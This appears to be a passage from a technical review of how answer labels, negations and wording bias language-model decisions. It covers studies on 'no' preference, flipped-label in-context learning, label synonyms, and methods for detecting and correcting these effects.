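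Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found evidence of both tendencies. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they asked GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 either to give advice or to answer as a research participant. The first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

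Cheung and colleagues preregistered the second study, which had 490 human participants. It confirmed the omission bias and found a separate preference for "no" in every model except GPT-4o. The human participants did not show this preference. The affected models' decisions could depend on the phrasing of the question even when the physical action was the same. PsyPost reports that the preference appeared across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

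According to 404 Media, the paper suggests that companies may introduce or strengthen the preference for "no" when they fine-tune a model to behave like a good chatbot. Fine-tuning probably doesn't cause every wording effect, because Takayama and colleagues found signs of some in models that had only had their initial training. Their finding doesn't conflict with the paper's suggestion, because they studied different tendencies.

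In October 2026, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured caution and word preference separately. They used 1,880 questions about tools, such as whether using a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room. Each room or object has a state *v*, where 0 is normal, and each tool changes the state by an amount *m*. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the state to normal:

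$$\Delta U = |v| - |v+m|$$

A very dry room has a state of −2. A humidifier adds 2, which brings the state to 0, so the evidence is 2 − 0 = 2 and the answer is "yes". An industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3, which brings the state to −5, so the evidence is 2 − 5 = −3 and the answer is "no". In a dangerously wet room, with a state of 3, the correct answer is "no" for the humidifier and "yes" for the dehumidifier. To answer correctly, a model therefore has to use both the tool's effect and the room's state.

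For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each level of evidence and found the threshold τ at which the curve reaches one half. A threshold of 0 matches the rule, and a positive one means the model answers "yes" too rarely. They tested 44 open models. Among those that answered without a reasoning step, they could determine the threshold well for 21, and it was positive for 18 of these.

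They then reversed the question for 16 models, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" approved the action. A preference for "no", written *b*, makes a model look more cautious in the original wording and less cautious in the reversed one. If $\tau_d$ is the model's actual caution, then

$$\tau_{\text{original}} = \tau_d + b, \qquad \tau_{\text{reversed}} = \tau_d - b.$$

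For example, thresholds of 3.5 and −2.5 would mean a caution of 0.5 and a word preference of 3, so almost all of the apparent caution would come from the word. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B fit this pattern, with a word preference of 3 to 4 and a caution within one unit of zero. The other twelve models stayed cautious after Dong and colleagues removed the word preference.

The exact thresholds are less certain than these equations suggest. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers stayed below one half at every level of evidence, so the threshold depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond the data. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the threshold's sign and on the ranking of the models. The reversal is still good evidence, because a preference of 3 or 4 is large on an evidence scale from −3 to 3.

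Jev is also cautious on these questions. Its probabilities depend strongly on the labels when the options are called "yes" and "no". Dong and colleagues argue that Jev cannot be biased toward an answer word because it returns a probability, not text, but this argument works only for requests without such labels, such as a Noul question.

The two tendencies are also hard to separate in training. Dong and colleagues copied four models, shifted the copies' internal activity towards approving actions, and trained the original models to imitate the copies. On the tool questions, most of the resulting change reversed direction when they reversed the wording, so the models had mainly become readier to say "yes". But on two tests without yes/no answers, the two models they examined moved further towards acting than versions trained only to favour "yes", so these two had learnt more than a readiness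 to say "yes".

### Moral judgements in six languages

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They used up to 105 short stories about acceptable acts, contested acts and clear violations, and asked about each act with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right" or "oppose" and "support".

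Let $q_w$ be how often a model's answers count as condemning an act when the question is "Was it wrong?", and $q_r$ how often they do when the question is "Was it right?". The first takes a "yes" and the second a "no". The average is the model's judgement *s*, and half the difference is its preference for an answer word, *b*:

$$s = \frac{q_w+q_r}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_w-q_r}{2}$$

If a model says "yes" to "wrong?" 60% of the time and "no" to "right?" 82% of the time, *s* is 0.71 and *b* is −0.11. The average *b* in the study was also −0.11, and *b* was negative, in favour of "no", for all 48 combinations of a model and a language. The averages for single models ranged from −0.05 for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol to −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B. The size of *b* depended mostly on the combination of model and language, so one correction per model or per language would not remove the tendency towards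 "no".

Saying "no" to both questions can be consistent, though. Taking the last free seat on a bus isn't wrong, but few people would call it "right" in a moral sense. The scoring would count "no, it isn't right" as condemning the act. Huang and colleagues found the strongest lean towards "no" on acceptable stories, where one would expect such answers, so part of the lean may reflect what "right" and "wrong" mean.

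The lean reversed when the models used letters to choose between two complete statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". They then favoured the statement that contained the term from the question, by 0.08 on average and again in all 48 combinations. This looks like mild acquiescence. The reversal may have come from removing the word "no" or from removing the chance to reject both terms.

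These preferences barely changed how the models ranked the stories. The median correlation between scores from yes/no answers and scores from freely written sentences was 0.92. The preferences are therefore less of a concern for a study that compares clear violations with harmless acts than for one that reports what share of acts a model condemns.

### What "yes" means after a negative question

A person who says "yes" to "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" may mean "Yes, I agree" or "Yes, that's right, I don't agree". In Japanese, "hai" ("yes") normally confirms the negative, while German and French have special words, "doch" and "si", for contradicting it.

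To find out what the models meant, Huang and colleagues had them answer in a sentence starting with "yes" or "no". They classified each reply once by a fixed rule, which counted "yes" as the first word as support for the term in the question, and once by having another language model read the whole sentence. The two methods disagreed on 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Three stronger judges re-read a sample of the conflicting replies to negative questions and agreed with the language model in 93% to 96% of cases.

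The table shows how often the first word followed the fixed rule, judged by the rest of the sentence:

| Wording (first word follows the rule, %) | English | Chinese | German | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99 | 96 | 97 | 80 | 77 | 97 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97 | 21 | 58 | not tested | 41 | 91 |
| "Do you not agree?" | 22 | 47 | 59 | 42 | 42 | 78 |

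The differences within English are as large as those between languages. A program that reads "yes" as agreement would be right about almost every reply to "Don't you think...?" and wrong about most replies to "Do you not agree...?". The share for "Do you not agree...?" ranged from 1% to 50% across models, so a rule that reversed "yes" and "no" would work for some models but not others.

This also makes the preference for "no" hard to measure in negative questions. Under the fixed rule for reading the first word, *b* changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations, and its average shrank from −0.11 to −0.04. Most of this apparent change came from the rule, because the models' judgements had hardly changed. Sentences that began with a forced "yes" or "no" gave almost the same ranking of the stories as freely written sentences, with a median correlation of 0.94.

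### Ignoring "Is it false that"

A question that starts with "Is it false that" leaves less room for interpretation, because "yes" means that the statement is false. Azizi and colleagues put this phrase in front of yes/no questions from seven tasks, including general knowledge, film reviews and unfair contract terms. This reversed the correct answer to each question.

| Model (accuracy, %) | Original question | With "Is it false that" | With a warning as well |
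|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, Typed-Decisions | 64.2 | 35.8 | 35.5 |
| Laya, English | 65.8 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Laya, multilingual | 64.4 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| VON | 73.8 | 26.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.2 | 27.8 | 35.4 |

For Laya and VON, the two accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the phrase had no effect on the models' answers. Laya's Typed-Decisions checkpoint returned almost the same probability as before and gave the same answer to 98.3% of the questions. An instruction to pay attention to the negation did not help.

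VON fails in the same way, even though its program keeps option labels out of the model's input. The failure must therefore have a different cause from the label effect. A developer who switches from Laya to VON to avoid misleading labels would still get the wrong answer to most questions of the form "Is it false that the request is authorised?"

Azizi and colleagues consider Qwen2.5-1.5B less affected because it kept the same answer on only 79.7% of the questions. But its accuracy was 27.8%, and a model that ignored the phrase completely would have scored 30.8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed about a fifth of its answers, but more than half of those were originally wrong, and a wrong answer stays wrong when both it and the question are reversed. The warning raised the model's accuracy by 7.6 points, still well below 50%.

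The test used one phrase, and the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. These models may do better with a shorter negation, such as "unauthorised", and larger models may do better with both.

### Synonyms for agreeing and disagreeing

Developers can avoid "yes" and "no" by choosing labels such as "agree" and "disagree" or "favor" and "against". These pairs are common in *stance classification*, where a model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) tested how much the choice of labels matters. They collected synonyms from a dictionary database and from Claude, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and used the remaining sets in otherwise identical prompts on nine datasets.

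The table gives macro-F1 scores for the four datasets with two classes. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the scores for the worst set of labels, the dataset's own labels and the best set.

| Dataset and its own labels | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Flan-T5-xl, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| perspectrum: support/undermine | 0.74, 0.80, 0.87 | 0.38, 0.81, 0.91 | 0.84, 0.94, 0.94 |
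| ibmcs: pro/con | 0.59, 0.68, 0.83 | 0.30, 0.76, 0.90 | 0.81, 0.94, 0.96 |
| snopes: agree/refute | 0.54, 0.66, 0.77 | 0.44, 0.66, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.75, 0.81 |
| scd: for/against | 0.64, 0.71, 0.76 | 0.63, 0.75, 0.77 | 0.45, 0.63, 0.78 |

The gap in score between the best and worst labels exceeds 0.1 for every model on all nine datasets. The lowest scores suggest that some labels make a model give nearly the same answer every time. With two equally common classes, a model that always chose the same one would score 0.33, close to Llama 3.1's 0.30 on ibmcs. Li and colleagues saw this directly in other cases, such as a three-class dataset on which Flan-T5 almost always answered "support" when the labels were "support", "deny" and "neither".

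The words are not perfect synonyms, so a model may be right to treat them differently. Refuting a claim, for example, means more than disagreeing with it. The range also looks wider than it would in practice, because Li and colleagues picked the best and worst of many label sets on the same texts. Even so, a dataset's own labels, which developers usually copy, were often far from the best.

Longer labels are not an easy solution, because replacing "agree" with a phrase such as "agree with the claim" made little difference on average and lowered one score by more than 0.2. The order of the labels also mattered little on average, but on snopes, reversing a pair that had worked well could lower the score by more than 0.2.

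No pair of labels was always best. For Flan-T5, "pro" and "con" gave the highest score on scd, but "endorse" and "deny" did better on ibmcs. Li and colleagues also developed an automatic method for choosing labels. It chose "endorse" and "deny" for Llama 3 on all the stance datasets, but often chose different words for the other models. Labels tested on one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

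## Why a familiar label can outweigh a written definition

A model that reads "yes: The activity has an ordinary, authorised explanation" has two sources for the meaning of "yes", the definition and the word's ordinary use. A simplified formula, which none of the studies uses, can illustrate how the two might combine.

Let *e* be the evidence that the statement in the question is true, so that *e* is positive for a malicious alert and negative for a harmless one. Let *d* be the weight of the definition, *n* the weight of the label's ordinary meaning, and *c* a constant pull towards "yes", the same for every alert. The model selects the "malicious" definition when that definition's score is above zero:

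$$S_{\text{aligned}} = (d+n)\,e + c, \qquad S_{\text{exchanged}} = (d-n)\,e - c$$

In the aligned version, "yes" names the malicious definition, so the label and the definition push in the same direction. After the exchange, evidence of malice still supports the malicious definition through *d*, but through *n* it supports the word "yes", which now names the innocent definition. The constant pull also moves with the word to its new definition.

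Here are three imaginary models and four alerts:

| Model | Version | e = −2 | e = −1 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pull (d = 2, n = 0, c = 3) | aligned | −1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| | exchanged | −7 | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| Weak label meaning (d = 2, n = 1, c = 0) | aligned | −6 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| | exchanged | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong label meaning (d = 1, n = 2, c = 0) | aligned | −6 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
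| | exchanged | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The constant pull flips the decisions on the two middle alerts but keeps the alerts in the same order, so the AUC stays at 1. The weak label meaning brings the scores closer to zero without flipping any decisions. The strong label meaning flips all four decisions and lowers the AUC from 1 to 0. The ranking therefore reverses only when *n* is greater than *d*, whatever the value of *c*.

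### Two kinds of flip in Laya's results

If the label and the definition had fixed weights, exchanging the labels could only leave the AUC unchanged, lower it to 0.5 or change it to one minus its old value. None of these happened to Laya's AUC for yes/no, so the relative weights of label and definition must differ from question to question.

A rough calculation can test whether Laya's flips behave like reversals. Suppose that the label outweighs the definition in every flipped decision, which mirrors the score, and that all other scores stay as they were. If *q* is the flip rate and *A* the aligned AUC, the expected AUC after the exchange is

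$$q^2(1-A) + (1-q)^2A + q(1-q).$$

Pairs in which both decisions flipped are reversed, pairs in which neither flipped keep their order, and mixed pairs come out about even. (This assumes that flips are equally common among positive and negative cases, and that the two groups' scores are roughly mirror images.) Applied to the figures from Sun and colleagues, it gives:

| Model and labels | Flip rate | AUC, aligned | AUC, exchanged: expected | AUC, exchanged: measured |
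|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, yes/no | 76.9% | 0.938 | 0.26 | 0.232 |
| Laya, false/true | 49.7% | 0.962 | 0.50 | 0.577 |
| Laya, absent/present | 47.8% | 0.945 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Laya, rejected/accepted | 45.8% | 0.908 | 0.53 | 0.636 |
| Laya, negative/positive | 48.3% | 0.826 | 0.51 | 0.758 |
| Jev, yes/no | 32.5% | 0.815 | 0.61 | 0.581 |

The yes/no flips fit the assumption well in both Jev and Laya. Jev's AUC stays above 0.5 because the definition still outweighs the label on most questions. Negative/positive is the clear exception. It flips about as many of Laya's decisions as false/true does, but the AUC barely falls, so many of those flips must have left the order of the cases intact, as a constant pull towards one of the two words would.

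### A pull that ignores the case

Researchers knew about constant pulls toward particular labels long before typed decision models. Azizi and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues established in 2021 that a language model's label probabilities contain a large prior that doesn't depend on the input. Zhao's team measured this prior by giving the model an input without content, then corrected for it by dividing the model's label probabilities by the ones measured this way. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found a related preference for particular option identifiers, such as "A".

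An input without content has *e* = 0, so its score is *c*. Subtracting *c* from every other score removes the constant pull in both versions. But the exchanged score is then (*d* − *n*)*e*, which still falls as *e* rises if *n* is greater than *d*. Azizi and colleagues separate the two faults for a similar reason. A model can favour "yes" on every input even if the options have no definitions, but it can follow the label instead of the definition only where the two can disagree.

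A constant pull seems to explain part of the results on PolicyBench, the synthetic support tickets. When "hold" named the option with the policy, the answers from Laya's English checkpoint barely changed from ticket to ticket, which is what a large *c* would produce. A constant pull cannot explain the reversal with yes/no, where Laya's answers changed with the cases but in the wrong direction.

PolicyBench also differs from the yes/no questions because "escalate" has a meaning of its own, whereas "yes" gets its meaning from the question about the alert. The same evidence therefore supports "yes" and the affirmative definition. Models might associate "escalate" with tickets that sound urgent, while the correct decision under the policy depends on the customer's plan and a refund. If *u* stands for how urgent a ticket sounds, the aligned score becomes *de* + *nu* + *c*. When *u* is unrelated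 to *e*, the label adds noise, which lowers accuracy but doesn't reverse the ranking. This would explain why meaningful labels do less damage on PolicyBench than exchanged labels do in yes/no questions, but nobody has measured which tickets models associate with the word "escalate".

### Meanings learned before any decision training

*n* most likely comes from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of ordinary text, in which "yes" usually follows something true. Earlier results fit this explanation. Random strings used as labels cause few flips, while polar words that Laya never produced in its training cause many. Ordinary language models with no decision training also follow labels.

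VON provides stronger evidence because its program normally hides the labels. Its accuracy still collapsed when Azizi and colleagues wrote contradictory labels into its input. They didn't retrain VON, so it must already have learnt to respond to those words. It may have learnt this in pretraining, or from requests in which a developer left out the definition, since VON's program then shows the label.

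Researchers have also tried to give words new meanings through examples. They show a model positive reviews labelled "negative" and negative reviews labelled "positive", then ask it to label a new review. Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in six two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that adopts the flipped meanings scores below 50%.

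The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correctly labeled examples to 22.5% with flipped labels, so it followed the examples most of the time. If it had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, and smaller models in other families hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override a label's meaning and small ones can't. When they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", the small models lost much more accuracy than the large ones, which suggests that the small models had relied more on what the labels mean.

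### A measure that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment on eight tasks with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using one to eight examples. The main result was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't adopt inverted meanings from a few examples.

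The measure can't support that conclusion. If *y* is the true label, φ(*y*) the label that the flipped examples call for and *ŷ* the model's answer, the override rate is

$$P\big(\hat{y} = y \;\text{ and }\; \hat{y} = \varphi(y)\big).$$

For a positive review, *y* is POS and φ(*y*) is NEG, so no answer can match both. A model that switched perfectly would always answer NEG and have an override rate of zero. A model that ignored the examples would also have a rate of zero. The tasks with three or four labels shift each label to the next one, so *y* and φ(*y*) always differ there too.

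Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures are more useful. In a two-class task, every valid answer that doesn't match the true label matches the flipped one. The table gives the share of such answers on SST-2, the film reviews, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Model (answers that follow the flipped examples, %) | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 21.5 | 16.6 | 33.6 | 62.6 |
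| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 13.4 | 23.6 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 21.7 | 35.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16.0 | 20.8 | 26.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0 | 12.1 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 37.0 |

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the flipped examples on almost two-thirds of the reviews, and in all eight models that share still rose from four examples to eight. Across the five two-class tasks, more than half of the answers followed the flipped examples in 13 of the 40 combinations of model and task. In a few of these combinations, the model was probably making errors rather than learning from the examples. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, answered only 42.9% of one paraphrase task correctly even when the examples were correct.

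The models did worse on tasks with more labels. After eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the shifted label in 21% to 27% of cases, less often than random choice would. So the data support a weaker claim than the paper's, that eight examples rarely teach a small model a complete new mapping. The prompt also still included the instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, so a model that labeled a good review POS was following that instruction.

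In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model improved at giving the flipped labels when it had examples to learn from, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. This is further evidence that small models can learn flipped labels at least partly, even if they don't master them.

### Why eight examples may be too few

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how examples accumulate. Let *o* be the odds that the model acts on a new pattern rather than its usual one, *b* the logarithm of these odds before any examples, and *N* the number of examples:

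$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant γ describes how much the examples contribute, and α describes how quickly each further example loses value. If *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds after 16 examples are −2, so the model follows the new pattern 12% of the time. The rate rises to 50% after 36 examples and 88% after 64. A researcher who stopped at eight examples would see a rate of 4% and might decide that the model couldn't learn the pattern.

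In most of their experiments, Bigelow and colleagues tried to get a model to answer as a particular personality would. They also tested it on financial news sentences with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" permuted. The model learned the new mapping, but it needed substantially more examples than for the personalities. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour.

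This result is about learning from examples, which is a different task from reading a definition. A model learning from examples has to infer that the labels were swapped, and a few odd examples could just as well be mistakes. In the exchange by Sun and colleagues, the request gives the new pairing explicitly, so Laya's failure is harder to excuse than that of a model that has seen eight oddly labeled reviews. But each further example adds evidence, while a definition usually appears only once, so a model that adopts flipped labels after 32 examples may still give too little weight to one written sentence.

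### What fine-tuning rewards

The second and third imaginary models at the start of this section have the same aligned scores, −6, −3, 3 and 6, although one mostly uses the definition and the other mostly uses the label. Training on aligned requests doesn't favor either model, because it rewards a large sum of *d* and *n* however the sum is divided. If the labels are the same two words throughout and the definitions change from question to question, the labels may well be easier to learn to use than the definitions. That would explain why Laya can use definitions when the labels are neutral but seems to make little use of them when a label already suggests an answer.

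The best evidence on what fine-tuning does to label meanings comes from Wei and colleagues' comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after training on tasks written as instructions. When the labels in the examples were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. So instruction tuning made the models better at learning a mapping from examples, but it strengthened the ordinary meanings of the labels even more. The training used natural labels, which fits the idea that aligned training lets *n* grow.

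The influence of a label's usual meaning is evidently not fixed once pretraining ends, because training on flipped labels can weaken it. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which a model reads walking directions and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, "No" means that they do. Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters performed very poorly when it was only given examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on flipped answers worked much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples.

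None of this isolates the effect of training with particular answer words, and the comparison of label pairs on Laya couldn't either.

### Choosing an answer and finding its label

A model might also decide correctly and then return the wrong label. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for these two steps inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 school science questions with four lettered options, and a simpler task in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks what colour it is.

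One experiment used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity at one point in the text. Right after the last option, a probe could already identify the winning option from activity in the middle layers. At the words that introduce the answer, a probe could do so only from later layers.

With the options in their usual order, "the third option" and "option C" are the same thing, so this doesn't show which of them the probes had found. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, left the option texts in place and tested the same probes again. After the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Near the answer, they could identify the letter but not the position. The models seemed to choose a text first and attach a letter to it later, a step researchers call *binding*.

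A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also intervened with *activation patching*. They ran a model on an original prompt and on a changed one in which the correct letter or text had moved. Then they copied part of the internal activity from the original run into the changed run and measured how far the score of the original answer, ℓ, recovered:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}$$

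A value of 0 means the copied activity had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the score. Copying the winner's identity had almost no effect right after the last option, but a large effect at the final opening bracket, just before the answer letter. This is consistent with the model binding the winner to its letter at a late step.

Another result makes the two steps look less separate. Wong and colleagues changed the model's activity at the line break after each option, altering only the part that encodes whether that option is correct. Faithfulness was 0.38 to 0.87 when they matched the options of the two prompts by letter, but −0.28 to 0.05 when they matched them by text. So some of the information about which option is correct already depends on the letters before the model has read the whole list.

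Failed binding could produce Laya's reversal only if it favoured the conventional word, for example by turning the decision "malicious" into "yes" whatever the request says. If binding failed at random, a model would return either label about equally often, and its ranking would be lost rather than reversed. A failure that favoured the conventional word would show that the label's ordinary meaning takes effect during binding, but not why that meaning outweighs the definition.

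The account also fits Laya poorly, because Laya scores markers and never has to produce a label. It has no later step where a correct choice could get the wrong name, so if it scores the wrong option highest, the fault must lie in how it combined the label and the definition. A late binding error is more plausible in a language model that writes its answer, such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose written replies became much less accurate on PolicyBench when the labels were swapped.

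Wong and colleagues' probes could test this in a language model with exchanged yes/no labels, by checking which definition the probe identifies after the last option. If the probe identifies the right definition and the model still returns the wrong word, binding has failed. If the probe already identifies the wrong definition, the label has influenced the choice itself. Their experiments used only letters as labels, which have no meaning that could conflict with a definition.

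### Does a more capable model avoid the problem?

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that size helps, but later evidence is mixed. In Krishna Kumar's data, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model followed flipped examples less often than both the smaller and the larger Gemma-3 models. Bornschein and colleagues' model was much larger than any of these and still did poorly when it had only examples. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas and found that neither size nor release date explained which response biases a model had, although that study didn't set labels against definitions.

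Comparisons between models of different sizes are easy to misread, because a weak model can look robust. On Bornschein and colleagues' flipped walking task, the methods that put examples in the prompt started well below chance because the model worked out the route but then answered with the ordinary meaning of "Yes". A model that was only fine-tuned, on fewer than ten examples, stayed closer to 50% and so scored better, apparently because it had not learned to solve the task. In the formula, such a model has small values of both *d* and *n*. Open-Jev's low flip rate may also reflect weakness rather than robustness.

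Easy cases can hide the effect in a strong model too. Huang describes a forced choice between two answers with the formula

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right),$$

where σ turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's view of the case, *m* the pull of the answer format and *s* how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. The sign before *m* depends on which answer the format favours. With *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, a clear case with θ = 0.8 gets a probability above 0.99 either way. A close case with θ = 0.1 gets 0.98 in one format and 0.12 in the other. A test made up of clear cases would find no effect, although the pull is the same in both.

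A fair test of capability therefore needs models that do well with aligned labels, some close cases, and written definitions as well as examples. Azizi and colleagues ran such a test on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and two of the larger ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, still lost about 30 points on the language tasks. Jev's size is unknown, and these studies can't show whether a much larger model would follow a definition that contradicts "yes".

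### Links without a causal test

In the models whose answers reverse, experimenters have directly changed only one step in the explanation, the presence of the label in the input. Removing the label from Laya's input ended the effect, and adding it to VON's input created one. The rest of the explanation relies on comparisons between labels or on experiments with other models.

Nobody has shown from Laya's internal activity that the ordinary meaning of "yes" causes the reversal. Laya's weights are public, so a researcher could test this by patching the model, as Wong and colleagues did with theirs. The researcher would replace the activity at "yes" with the activity at "0" from an otherwise identical request and see whether the correct ranking returns. The result would also depend on the layer patched, because the activity at "yes" already depends on the surrounding text.

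Bigelow and colleagues computed a direction in a language model's internal activity that separates the ordinary labelling from the flipped one. Pushing the activity along this direction changed how many examples the model needed before it switched labellings. This makes it plausible that label meanings can be adjusted by changing a model's internal activity. But their model was learning from examples and had no written definition to follow instead.

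The role of training is just as uncertain. Testing it would require copies of one model that differ only in whether their training labels always fit the definitions. If training on labels that always fit is the cause, the copy trained on mixed pairings should keep its ranking when "yes" and "no" swap definitions. If that copy still reversed its ranking, the meaning the words acquired in pretraining would be the more likely cause. Only TypeSafe could run either experiment on Jev.

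## Detecting and reducing the effect

A developer can check whether labels affect a model without knowing any correct answers. Azizi and colleagues propose sending the same request twice, with the same state, question and definitions, and changing only the labels. The developer then compares the probabilities by definition, whatever label each definition had. With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

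| Definition | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has an Enterprise plan and wants a refund. | "escalate": 0.60 | "A": 0.85 |
| The customer has no Enterprise plan or does not want a refund. | "hold": 0.40 | "B": 0.15 |

The ticket and the rule are the same in both calls, so if the model always gives the same output for the same request, the new labels raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.85. The decision didn't change, so a developer who compared only decisions would have missed the increase. If the probabilities match, as they did to six decimal places for VON, the model is probably relying on the definitions alone, which then have to be clear without the labels.

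A difference doesn't show which set of labels is better. For that, the developer needs some cases with known answers.

### Telling a label effect from noise

Azizi and colleagues recommend the test for hosted models too, but they give no baseline for models that can give different answers to the same request, such as Jev. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated the run. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev changed its answer to an identical question in 1.3% of cases, and that Mercury Decide, another hosted decision model, did so in 0.7%.

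A hosted model can change its decision between identical requests, so one pair of calls can't show whether relabelling the options had an effect. The developer needs to test many cases and send each original request at least twice to measure how often the decision changes without relabelling. If 4 of 300 decisions change between two identical runs, roughly 13 would have to change after relabelling for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

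The baseline also has to include as many attempts as the test. When Teng and colleagues sent Jev 31 identical copies of each question, the answer changed at least once on 5.1% of the questions. A developer who tried 30 sets of labels and counted any change would see changes on about as many questions even if the labels had no effect.

A model that gives the same answer each time a request is repeated can still change its answer when the request is written differently. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested twelve open imitations of Jev on 1,700 exam questions. When they sent each question eight times without changes, the models kept to the same option on 91.9% to 100% of the questions. They then varied the order of the options. Of the questions the models had first got right, they got 23.2% to 64.2% wrong in at least one of the other orders.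 The labels moved with their options, so this experiment measures the effect of order, not of labels.

The comparison has to go case by case because many answers can change while the total score barely moves. When Song and colleagues reversed the options for Jev 1.14, its choice changed on 409 questions, but its score rose by only seven. Of those choices, 113 went from right to wrong, 120 went from wrong to right, and 176 moved from one wrong option to another.

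### When agreement is misleading

A model that always gives the same answer will also be consistent when the labels change. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B can't do the task on PolicyBench, the synthetic support tickets, but its decisions rarely changed. A developer who saw only that consistency might conclude that the model follows the definitions.

One check is to remove the definitions and use meaningless labels. VON's accuracy on PolicyBench then falls from 85.2% to 50.0%, so it must have been using the definitions. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stays at about 50%.

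Another check is to compare the model's answers to real tickets with its answer to an empty ticket, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. When the labels were swapped, Llama-3.1-8B gave every PolicyBench ticket the same answer as an empty one, so its decisions didn't depend on the tickets.

### Five corrections on one model

Azizi and colleagues measured several ways to reduce the effect. For Laya's Typed-Decisions checkpoint, which scores 74.2% on PolicyBench with the fitting labels "escalate" and "hold", the results were:

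| Correction | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the options A and B | 89.3 | one edit to the request |
| Remove the labels from the model's input | 89.1 | a change to the model's program |
| Correct with an empty state | 78.1 | one extra call per question |
| Tell the model to ignore the labels | 75.6 | one extra sentence per request |
| Use two sets of labels and set aside disagreements | 89.2 on the 81% of cases that remain | a second call per case, and a way to handle the other 19% |

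It is easy to tell the model that the labels are arbitrary identifiers and that the definitions determine the answer, but this gains only 1.4 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.0), less than a tenth of the gain from neutral labels.

Neutral labels give the largest gain here, but PolicyBench is a favourable test for them because "escalate" and "hold" contain almost no information about its policies. On the three older language tasks, where a name such as "positive" is a good clue to the answer, switching to A and B lowers the same checkpoint's score by 5.2 points. The drop is 5.5 points for the English checkpoint and 4.0 for the multilingual one.

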